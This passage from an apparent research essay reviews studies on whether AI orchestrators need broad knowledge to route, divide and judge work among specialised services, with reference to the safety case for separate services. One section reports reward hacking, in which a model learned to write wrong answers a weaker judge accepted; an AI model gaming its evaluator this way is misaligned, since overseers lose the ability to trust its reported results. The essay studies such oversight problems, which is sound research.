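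It is hard to tell whether a broader router would close the gap. Lu and colleagues tried about 10 times as much training data, larger networks for reading the questions, and more thorough training, and together these raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. But the largest question-reading network in their main comparison has about half a billion parameters, far too few to represent a broad orchestrator. Lu and colleagues suspect that the question alone doesn't contain enough information, and suggest letting the router see the beginning of each model's attempt. The router would then have to judge partial answers, which probably takes more knowledge of the subject than reading the question does.

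### Adding a new service

Coordinators differ in how easily they can start using newly released services. TRINITY's last layer has one output for each model, so an eighth model would require a new output and more training. The Conductor would receive only a number identifying a new model. After Nielsen and colleagues trained it further on random selections from its pool, it did well with only the weaker models available, but its training had already included all of those models. A nearest-neighbor router needs the new model's graded answers to a set of old questions. Orchestrator-8B needs only a written description of the model, so it could use an unfamiliar pool immediately.

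A standard exam may be a better guide to a service than a written description. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each language model 48 questions, 12 each in code, quantitative reasoning, basic mathematics and general knowledge, arranged from easy to hard. The grid of right and wrong answers is the model's competence fingerprint. For each new task, their system estimates how much the task draws on each of the four areas and weights the rows of the grid to match. Suppose a task is 70% quantitative reasoning and 30% general knowledge. If a model got the eighth quantitative reasoning question right and the eighth general knowledge question wrong, its combined score at that level of difficulty is 0.7.

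Wang and colleagues used fingerprints to decide how many copies of a single model should work on a task, in what roles, and which copies should exchange messages. Weaker models get larger teams. They didn't use fingerprints to choose between services, but a router could use the same grids to compare models. When Wang and colleagues replaced the fingerprints with written descriptions, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell by 3.1 points and the system processed about twice as much text. Those descriptions covered traits such as a model's size and general character, so they were probably less informative than Su and colleagues' summaries of actual performance.

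A new model only has to take the exam once, and the rest of the system needs no retraining. Wang and colleagues tested this with two models they had not used to build the system. On 153 questions from a broad test of academic knowledge, the system answered one more correctly than an earlier method when using the first model, and three more when using the second. With a third new model, on two new benchmarks, it gained 2 to 3 points and used a third less text. These gains are small, but they suggest that a short exam can replace much of what a coordinator would otherwise learn about a service through experience.

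The fingerprints are limited as a basis for routing because of how Wang and colleagues chose the questions. To rank the questions by difficulty, they tested them on four models of increasing strength and discarded any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This produces a consistent scale, but it removes the kind of question that would reveal a specialist. A router using these fingerprints would have a measure of each model's strength in four broad areas, but could still miss a generally weaker service that is the only one able to do a particular job.

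## Dividing a task among services

An orchestrator often has to divide a large task into parts, whereas a router receives a question that someone has already cut to a manageable size. The orchestrator has to foresee which parts depend on one another, put them in a workable order, and write each specialist a brief.

Service descriptions help less with dividing a task than with routing. A description can state that a service simulates batteries, but it is unlikely to state whether a bigger battery needs a new charging schedule, which depends on facts about batteries and electricity prices. Training on graded answers is also less informative here. When a router picks the wrong model for a question, the low grade can be traced to that one choice, but when a plan with eight parts fails, the grade doesn't show which part was wrong. Step 3, that the orchestrator needs knowledge related to many fields,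 therefore looks more plausible for dividing work than for routing it.

### A reasonable plan that raised the bill

The building manager in the opening example asked about a more efficient cooling plant and a larger battery. The obvious plan is to have specialists make the two changes, then simulate the building and compare the results. Jiang and colleagues had OptAgent carry out a similar plan for a day in August.

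The day's energy cost rose by 19.5%, even though each specialist's part went well. Cooling used 8.4% less energy, the battery went through fewer charging cycles, and the building stopped drawing power from the grid at peak hours.

The battery was still charging on a fixed schedule. With the upgrade, the building drew 21.3% more electricity from the grid over the whole day, and the bigger battery captured none of the solar power that had been going to waste. Pre-cooling the rooms used some of that solar power, which reduced the cost increase to 14.3%.

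A battery's size and its charging schedule depend on each other, so a plan that changes the size should include a step that reconsiders the schedule. OptAgent has a specialist for controllers, and an orchestrator that understood batteries could have assigned it that step before the second simulation. Without that knowledge, an orchestrator would have had no reason to suspect a gap, because the plan had a step for everything the manager mentioned. Jiang and colleagues blame the simple charging rules, not the plan, and the orchestrator did answer the question it received. Still, a manager reading the answer might reject the battery when the better decision was to change the schedule.

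An orchestrator that knows little about a field could ask the specialists before it plans. The battery specialist could probably explain that size and schedule depend on each other. Asking works less well when the dependency crosses fields. In this building, pre-cooling raised the share of solar power that the building used itself, and neither a cooling specialist nor a solar specialist would necessarily think to mention that. Somebody has to know a little about both fields or discover the connection by simulating the whole building.

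Writing the brief takes similar knowledge. The manager asked for rooms 2°C cooler for two hours but didn't specify which two. Anyone who knows why people pre-cool buildings would choose the hours just before electricity becomes expensive, while a specialist that knew only about cooling plants might choose any two. Reid and colleagues list wrong assumptions about what another agent knows as one of the main ways that teams of agents fail. An orchestrator could leave out the hours because it doesn't know they matter, or because it assumes the specialist already knows they do.

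### OptAgent's benchmark

To measure how well OptAgent divides work, Jiang and colleagues wrote 53 requests, ranging from a single tool call to jobs for several specialists with several tools each. They tried five language models as the orchestrator and the same five as the specialists, which makes 25 pairings. They ran every request with every pairing in three planning modes, for a total of 3,975 runs.

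Each request came with a written list of the expected specialists, tools, steps and input values. The tool score is the share of expected tools that the system used, and the plan score is the share of expected steps that it carried out in the right order. If the expected plan is to simulate the building, upgrade the battery, simulate again and compare, a system that runs both simulations before upgrading the battery still gets a plan score of 75%, because three of the four steps match in order. But the comparison would be worthless because the two simulations would be identical.

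Average scores for each planning mode were as follows, in percent.

| Planning mode | Specialists | Tools | Plan | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator plans in one pass, with every tool's schema | 27 | 22 | 22 | 34 |
| Orchestrator plans in two passes, with schemas only for the tools it picked | 72 | 69 | 67 | 70 |
| Orchestrator sets the order and outcomes, specialists choose tools and inputs | 75 | 64 | 60 | 63 |

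Planning in two passes more than doubled every score, although the models' knowledge was unchanged. Part of their apparent inability to divide a task therefore comes from difficulty with very long instructions, which engineers can fix without giving the orchestrator more knowledge.

In the third mode, no score was more than 7 points lower than with two-pass planning, but the runs took about 36% longer because each specialist had to work out what to do. Much of the knowledge needed for briefing can evidently move to the specialists.

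The choice of orchestrator mattered much more than the choice of specialists. With GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator, accuracy stayed high even when the specialists ran on small models. Better specialists helped little when the orchestrator was weak. Jiang and colleagues explain that once a plan sends work to the wrong specialist or puts the steps in the wrong order, the specialist's ability hardly matters. Half the runs scored above 70%, 46.1% scored below 30%, and very few fell in between.

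Specialists also generally did better when they followed the orchestrator's plan. In the two modes where the orchestrator wrote detailed instructions, specialists followed them in 82.7% of runs. When they departed from the plan, accuracy was 26.2% lower. The most common departure was leaving out a tool, which lowered accuracy by 39.1%, but changing an input value raised it by 9.9%. Specialists more capable than their orchestrator departed from its plans more often, and their departures still lowered accuracy.

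These are the clearest results in favor of a capable orchestrator, but the scoring favors that conclusion. It mostly measures planning and selection, which are the orchestrator's work in two of the three modes. A specialist that leaves out an expected tool automatically loses marks, even if it found a quicker way to the right answer. Changing an input value did raise the score, but few other departures could have.

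Larger models didn't always do better. The model with 4 billion parameters failed completely in 49.3% of its runs, while the one with 1.7 billion did so in 45.2%. On requests that needed several specialists, the larger of the two chose the right tools 44.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the smaller. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the 4-billion-parameter model tried to improve on its instructions but wasn't capable enough to do so. The largest model they ran on their own computers, with 30 billion parameters, sometimes did worse than one with 9 billion, possibly because it was more likely to crash or run out of time.

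The benchmark can't test breadth, because all 53 requests concern building energy and the five models differ in many ways besides how much they know, such as how reliably they follow a required format. The results support the claim that an orchestrator must be competent, which is weaker than the claim in step 4 that it must be a generalist. The benchmark also doesn't show how a purpose-built specialist would perform when given a bad plan, because OptAgent's specialists are general models too.

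### Weak orchestrators with strong workers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result when they mixed strong and weak models in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Their teams, each with an orchestrator and three workers, worked on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 100 questions whose answers require information from several websites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is calculated from the differences that Kim and colleagues report.

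| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |

In all three families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers. But the gaps are only 2 to 5 points, and with 100 questions, any of them could be due to chance. If the roles made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that all three gaps favored strong workers.

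The orchestrator's strength mattered here too. Replacing the strong orchestrator with a weak one lowered the GPT team's score by 13 points and the Gemini team's by 14. The Claude team's score fell by only 1 point, but that figure is uncertain because Kim and colleagues elsewhere give the all-strong Claude team's score as 32% instead of 43%. If 32% is correct, the Claude team with the weak orchestrator scored well above the all-strong team.

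Gemini 2.5 Pro also directed a team of GPT-5 workers. Although both models were strong, this team answered only 17% of questions correctly, fewer than any other team in the table. GPT-5 workers did twice as well under a GPT-5 orchestrator. Lane and Lubatkin found that a firm's ability to learn depends on its partner, and an orchestrator's effectiveness may similarly depend on which models it directs.

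The two studies' results probably differ partly because Jiang and colleagues scored the plan, while Kim and colleagues scored the final answer, which gave good workers more chance to make up for a mediocre plan. The tasks also differ. A web research question is fairly easy to divide, since several workers can search for different things at once and the hard part is finding the information, whereas changing a building's configuration in the wrong order ruins every later step.

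An orchestrator may also need a minimum level of ability, above which further improvement matters less. Kim and colleagues' weak models were probably all better than GPT-4o-mini, the best orchestrator in the OptAgent benchmark. If so, the studies are compatible, and the minimum could be well below the ability of today's leading models. The small trained coordinators from the previous section, such as Orchestrator-8B, are also consistent with this explanation.

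### Deciding whether to divide at all

Some tasks shouldn't be divided. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents on six benchmarks, giving both the same total computing budget. On a set of financial research questions, a single agent averaged 34.9% and a team with an orchestrator averaged 63.1%. But on PlanCraft, which tests planning in the game Minecraft, the single agent averaged 56.8% and the team averaged 28.2%.

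The financial questions divide naturally, since one worker can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. PlanCraft's tasks, however, are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid, and crafted the wall. A team of agents gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every worker could already see the inventory, so only the third had anything useful to do. The workers also spent effort on messaging each other, which left less for the task than the single agent had.

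The researchers in these experiments decided in advance to use a team. An orchestrator that could choose whether to use one would need to know enough about the game to see that its steps are quick and have to happen in order. This knowledge is modest, but it concerns the task rather than the services.

Measurements might replace some of this knowledge. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical rule that predicts how well each of five ways of organizing agents will do, based on facts such as the number of tools and how well one agent does alone. The rule correctly predicted the best option in 87% of held-out test cases. But when they applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the same arrangement would be best for all three, and a different one did better each time.

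Their most reliable finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, and the benefit tends to disappear once that agent can solve about 45% of the tasks alone. As general models improve, they will pass that point on more tasks. An orchestrator built on such a model might then do best by doing much of the work itself, which is close to Shah's prediction that a unified agent would overtake the services.

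### Planning experiments for somebody else to run

Research is harder to divide among services because nobody knows at the start what all the steps will be. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated planning experiments from programming them. One model, the Researcher, decided what experiment to run, described it in words and interpreted the results. A second, the Coder, wrote and ran the program. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in results came from the Researcher.

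A published example of a brief shows how much a planner has to foresee. The task is to choose text in nine languages for training a small language model on 500 million tokens, or word fragments. The Researcher asks for an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens per language. The collection has only about 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Researcher also instructs the Coder to repeat the Zulu text until its share is full, and to do the same for Basque. The brief also specifies the order of the documents, the training settings and the results to report for each language. A monitoring program checks that each brief leaves no research decisions to the Coder.

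The benchmark has eight AI research tasks and allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to play the Researcher with the same Coder, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's score is its compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

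GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, so an expert could match its results with about 3% of the computing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. A strong Coder did not make up for a weak Researcher. Once older models had a working solution, they often spent the rest of the attempt just adjusting its settings. This result is closer to OptAgent's than to Kim and colleagues', probably because research is mostly deciding what to try next.

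Jaffe and Sherburn found signs that the better planners drew on more prior knowledge. They had a model classify 540 of the solutions the Researchers submitted. Most solutions from the less efficient attempts followed a single known recipe, while most from the more efficient ones combined several published methods in a new way. None of the 540 included a component missing from the literature. Good planning here consisted largely of knowing what others had done and seeing what would fit together, much as Cohen and Levinthal would expect.

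A planner doesn't have to know all of this beforehand. The Researchers had internet access, and when Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting, it searched the literature much more widely. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the uncertainty range includes no improvement. It also began predicting results and deciding when it would abandon an experiment, so the wider reading may not have caused the increase.

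Vague goals made planning harder. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, as often happens in real research. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both models had to guess what the final test would reward and build their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which predicted the final scores poorly.

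Separating the planner from the programmer seems to have done little harm to quality. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs as a single agent and 0.84 when it planned and another copy programmed. The single agent cost about half as much to run. The quality result is mildly encouraging for Drexler's model, since a planner can direct work whose code it never sees. But the planner and programmer were the same general-purpose model, and a planner that couldn't program might write worse briefs.

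TasteVal tests depth in one field. The human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began. An orchestrator for AI research would need similar depth, but these results don't suggest that it would also need to know chemistry or law. If other fields are similar, planners who are each expert in one field could do much of the dividing. Something would still have to divide tasks that cross fields, as the battery example did on a small scale.

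### Ten thousand copies of one model

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. If the agents had been narrow specialists, the group would be the most impressive example so far of the kind of system Drexler described.

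As far as anyone outside the company can tell, OpenAI did not divide its work on the Navier–Stokes proof among specialized services. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), one internal general-purpose model powered all the agents. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they exchanged messages within their groups. OpenAI describes no specialist agents or central orchestrator. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the finished proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check it.

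OpenAI's staff did much of the high-level division of work themselves. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two requiring a proof that flows stay smooth and two requiring a proof that they don't, and the staff assigned the two kinds to separate groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents from other problems to work on it and gave them the new result to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

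Human mathematicians had also broken the problem down before the agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had combined an endless series of well-behaved layers to build solutions that reach infinite speed. The one remaining hurdle was keeping the outside force smooth when the layers came together. The article reports that the proof relied heavily on their work. It took years of specialist knowledge to see that only this hurdle remained, and the agents could read about it.

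How the agents divided the work within a group is not public. They presumably settled much of it among themselves, since they sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. A group that size is far larger than the results of other studies would support. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent processed the least text on software projects when there were about eight agents, and more as others joined. But that study measured efficiency, and OpenAI was willing to spend several million dollars on computing.

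Dividing a task is easier in one respect when the agents are copies of one model. An agent can expect a copy of itself to understand whatever it understands, so it has less to explain in a brief. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the agents' background knowledge overlaps completely. They have something new to tell one another only because each has been working on something different. However, they may all miss the same thing, a risk that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. The Navier–Stokes result therefore shows that a very large group can divide a hard problem when every member is a capable generalist, but not whether narrow services could have done the same.

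## Judging and combining what services return

Checking an answer can take far less knowledge than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, held roughly that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 found a counterexample, announced in 216 characters. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant with a computer algebra program and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse.

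Judging is the orchestrator's job closest to what Cohen and Levinthal called recognizing the value of outside knowledge, so step 1 should apply to it most directly. How much prior knowledge judging takes depends on how the orchestrator can check the work. Sometimes a program can check it, or there is a known answer or an experiment to compare it with. Otherwise, somebody has to read the work and understand it.

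### Outputs that a program can check

An operator is a rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind must keep some smaller part of the space, called a closed subspace, within itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published an operator that keeps no such subspace within itself, with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program that checks a Lean proof applies fixed rules of logic to each step and needs no other mathematics built in.

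Go Check Yourself, a site that audits such proofs, rebuilt this one and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) also covers whether the formal statement is the one people cared about, which no checker can determine. Mathematicians had built counterexamples on Banach spaces in the 1980s, but the open problem concerns Hilbert spaces, a narrower class. If the formal statement had allowed any Banach space, a valid proof would have established something already known.

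The auditors traced the statement's definitions back to the basics and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed. The statement is false without that requirement, and they confirmed that the proof then failed. These checks take some knowledge of what a Hilbert space is and why it matters here, but much less than finding the operator does.

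A program can sometimes check the statement too. Anthropic's agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a comparison program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. This worked because somebody had already added the statement to the library, which won't be the case for a client's new question.

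Checkers can also be faulty. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a bug it found in Lean that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the invariant subspace audit used a later version. Running several separately written checkers is a sensible precaution and requires no knowledge of mathematics.

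A proof checker verifies only the formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow does not correspond to its prose proof. The theorem that Lean checked still stands, but an orchestrator that gave the prose proof to another service to build on would be passing along an argument Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, but a mathematician can usually settle what a particular statement means.

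### Outputs compared with a known answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges can grade answers to questions that they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200, and people graded the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges.

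In one test, the judge had to pick the correct one of two responses. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| What GPT-4o could compare the responses with | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A person's correct answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

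Without help, GPT-4o could still judge some work that it couldn't have done, since agreement of 0.30 is well above chance, but it had lost most of its ability to judge. The questions it got wrong may also be harder to grade, but giving it a correct answer brought agreement back up to 0.83, so most of the loss seems to come from not knowing the answer. This is among the most direct published demonstrations of step 1 in a machine.

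It also shows how to get around step 1. A small model with correct reference answers could grade better than GPT-4o without them, but someone has to supply those correct answers. GPT-4 had written the reference answers in the older benchmark, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or badly reasoned. When they gave judges deliberately wrong references, agreement on individual responses fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference.

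Judges much stronger than GPT-4o, which is an old model, have the same trouble. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of some group of cells. The researchers computed the right answers from 45,441 records of real devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered every question and were right 20.4% of the time. Three judges graded the answers, and the table gives their agreement with the truth on the same scale.

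| Judge | With the right answer | With the passages the system had retrieved | With only the question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Opus 5.5 is far more capable than the model that wrote the responses, so a lack of general ability can't explain its poor score without the key. A judge can't work out the median of several hundred measurements by reading a few passages, but an orchestrator could call a service to calculate it without knowing anything about solar cells.

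One of the six systems calculated its answers by querying the database. Without an answer key, the judge, Opus 5.5, accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, the highest rate of the six, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. When the judge could see the queries and their results, the rate fell to 26.0%. Some of the mistakes it then caught were statistical, such as taking a mean when the question asked for a median. Others were chemical, such as a filter that grouped lead-free tin cells with tin–lead alloys, which an orchestrator would need to know some chemistry to notice.

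An experiment can replace an answer key, as when a programmer runs code on test cases, but somebody has to choose one that tests the right thing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that some tasks in the programming benchmark BigCodeBench had tests that didn't match the written specification. A program can fail such a test even though it does what the client asked, or pass without doing it. A formal statement in Lean can also fail to capture what was intended, but the risk is greater when the specification is in ordinary English.

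### Outputs that only an informed reader can assess

Legal opinions and business strategies have no answer key, so researchers often study the judging of such work through tasks with known answers, which they hide from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and a weaker model judge whether each solution was right. In some runs, the solver could only argue for its own solution. In others, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solver.

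The table shows the percentage of problems each model could solve alone. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages the judge's success at identifying right solutions and wrong ones.

| Solver and judge | Task | Solver alone | Judge alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
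| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7 | 65.2 | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be chance. The critic helped most where the gap in ability was widest, so a judge doesn't have to be nearly as capable as the solver to benefit from good criticism. Elasky and colleagues think it also mattered whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge tested the critic's claims or just repeated them. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge usually worked through the problem for itself without a critic, but did so in less than a third of the reviewed cases with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the puzzles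 were also much harder than the programming problems.

The strong models were also better at checking than at solving, judging 76% to 91% of solutions correctly but solving 60% to 74% of the problems. The checking scores are less impressive than they seem, because a checker that approved every solution would be right about as often as the solver was.

A judge can test a critic's claim about a puzzle against the puzzle's examples. Testing a claim that a legal argument overlooks an important precedent is much harder, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to tasks like this.

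*BenGER* (2026) compares AI judges with human reviewers on solutions to German legal problems. GPT-5.4-mini's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, though the reviewers disagreed a good deal among themselves. Measured against a single expert's marks, the model passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but it failed on solutions written by AI, which are mostly what an orchestrator would read. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an earlier comparison using a Polish legal exam, found that AI marks differed substantially from the examiners', but the models it tested are now well out of date.

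*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that models' scores on general tests didn't predict how closely they agreed with human annotators about whether a model's responses were safe. Knowledge tested in a given language also didn't predict how well a model judged in that language. If judging took broad knowledge, the most knowledgeable models should be the best judges, so these results are evidence against step 4. The evidence is not very strong, because judging safety is largely a matter of applying a definition, while judging a chemist's report presumably depends more on knowing chemistry.

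### Putting the parts together

Even if every service's work passes its own check, the combination can be wrong. Suppose an orchestrator is preparing a plan for a café. One service forecasts 1,000 customers a day, assuming that a coffee costs $5. Another calculates that the café has to charge $7 to cover its costs. A plan that multiplies the two to get $7,000 a day would overestimate revenue, because fewer people will come at the higher price.

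An evaluator that looked at either result alone would approve it. The orchestrator could require each service to list its assumptions and have a program compare the lists, which would catch this mistake if the forecaster listed the price. If the forecaster didn't list it, the orchestrator would have to know that prices affect demand to catch the mistake, but it wouldn't need to know how to forecast demand.

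Open contradictions are easier to notice than hidden ones but can be harder to resolve. Go Check Yourself points out that two preprints from 2023 claim the opposite of Anthropic's result on invariant subspaces. Three proof checkers had accepted the new result, so the auditors knew which side to believe. But an orchestrator that received two conflicting legal opinions and couldn't follow either argument would have little basis for choosing between them.

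The best-known study of how groups of agents fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they examined more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking. They doubted that better models would be enough, since "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when badly structured. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better orchestration, which Cemri and colleagues tried in an early version of the study, weren't enough either.

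Other researchers have since applied the same categories to their own agents. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), inadequate checking was the smallest group, at 23.5% of failures, but approving a wrong result separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other kind of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, this error occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of this gap exists by definition, because an agent that ends with a wrong answer has usually approved it.

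*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found failures of correction in 94.9% of 3,211 failed debates between agents, a figure with the same weakness. The paper's comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both, at 35%, but agents stuck to a mistaken understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

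Pitre and colleagues also tested ways to reduce failures. Letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining facts from several documents. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference, and larger groups were more likely to talk a member out of a right answer. Putting the agents in a hierarchy didn't reduce failures overall either. These were mostly debates among general models, not specialists reporting to an orchestrator, but they suggest that an orchestrator would benefit more from better evidence than from consulting more agents.

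### Trusting an evaluator

An orchestrator that can't judge a legal opinion could send it to a service that can. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment did this job, and where they helped, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of the critics' own scores. The evaluators could be as narrow as the services they check, with one for law and another for chemistry, so the orchestrator would no longer need to know both fields for step 3.

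The orchestrator would still have to decide which evaluator to trust. If a service rated the evaluators, the orchestrator would have to decide whether to trust that service too. The regress ends when something other than another opinion can settle the matter, such as a proof checker, an experiment or an event in the world.

A track record can settle it if somebody has tested the evaluator on similar work with known answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate of how good a service is. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it approves 55% of a service's answers. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, then

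0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.55

which gives *p* = 0.5. Half the service's answers are right. An approved answer has a 0.45/0.55, or 82%, chance of being right, which may be good enough for choosing a restaurant and not for choosing a drug dose.

The calculation depends on accurate error rates, and these can change with the source of the work. If an orchestrator had measured Opus 5.5 only on the solar cell systems that searched text, it would expect Opus 5.5 to accept about a tenth of wrong answers and would badly misjudge the system that queried the database. An accurate overall figure can also hide mistakes. When it saw the retrieved passages, Opus 5.5 judged 20.8% of all the answers to be right, almost exactly the true figure, but it rejected a third of the right ones.

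An evaluator's record also becomes unreliable if services learn to produce whatever it rates highly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. The judge became less accurate as training went on, because the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. Training a critic to argue against the answers kept the judge accurate for much longer. An orchestrator relying on an evaluator's reputation would therefore need to know whether anyone had trained the services with rewards from that evaluator.

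Repeated trials are a good way to judge a service if each trial has a visible result, as with a chess engine that keeps winning. Asking an evaluator the same question again is much less useful, because it only reveals mistakes that change from one attempt to the next. When Han and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade a sample of answers without the answer key, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same, presumably including most of the wrong ones.

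Agreement among evaluators is strong evidence if they make their mistakes independently. If each of three evaluators is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of questions, the majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time, and adding more evaluators with the same blind spot won't change that. AI judges often share blind spots. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes two small judges whose scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34 but agreed more closely with each other. Pitre and colleagues suspect that teams built from a single model also leave shared mistakes unchallenged.

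Mixing models from different developers helps. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. An orchestrator can choose a mixed panel without knowing the subject, by looking up who built each model. But it can't be sure the models are independent, because developers train them on much of the same text.

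None of these methods would help much in judging a hospital's 10-year plan. Nobody has a record of how well evaluators judge such plans under present conditions, or can run the decade several times. A panel of evaluators might agree that the plan is sound because they all learned the same conventional wisdom about hospitals. Separate evaluators for staffing, finance and construction could each approve their own part and miss that the new wing opens two years before there are nurses to staff it. Either the orchestrator or the hospital's managers would have to understand the whole plan well enough to notice such a gap.

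## Whether a broad orchestrator defeats the safety case for separate services

Choosing a service, dividing a task and judging the results all take some knowledge of the services' fields, though often less than step 3 assumes. According to steps 4 to 6, an orchestrator that did have broad knowledge would be a broadly capable generalist, and the safety case would fail because it depends on there being no generalist.

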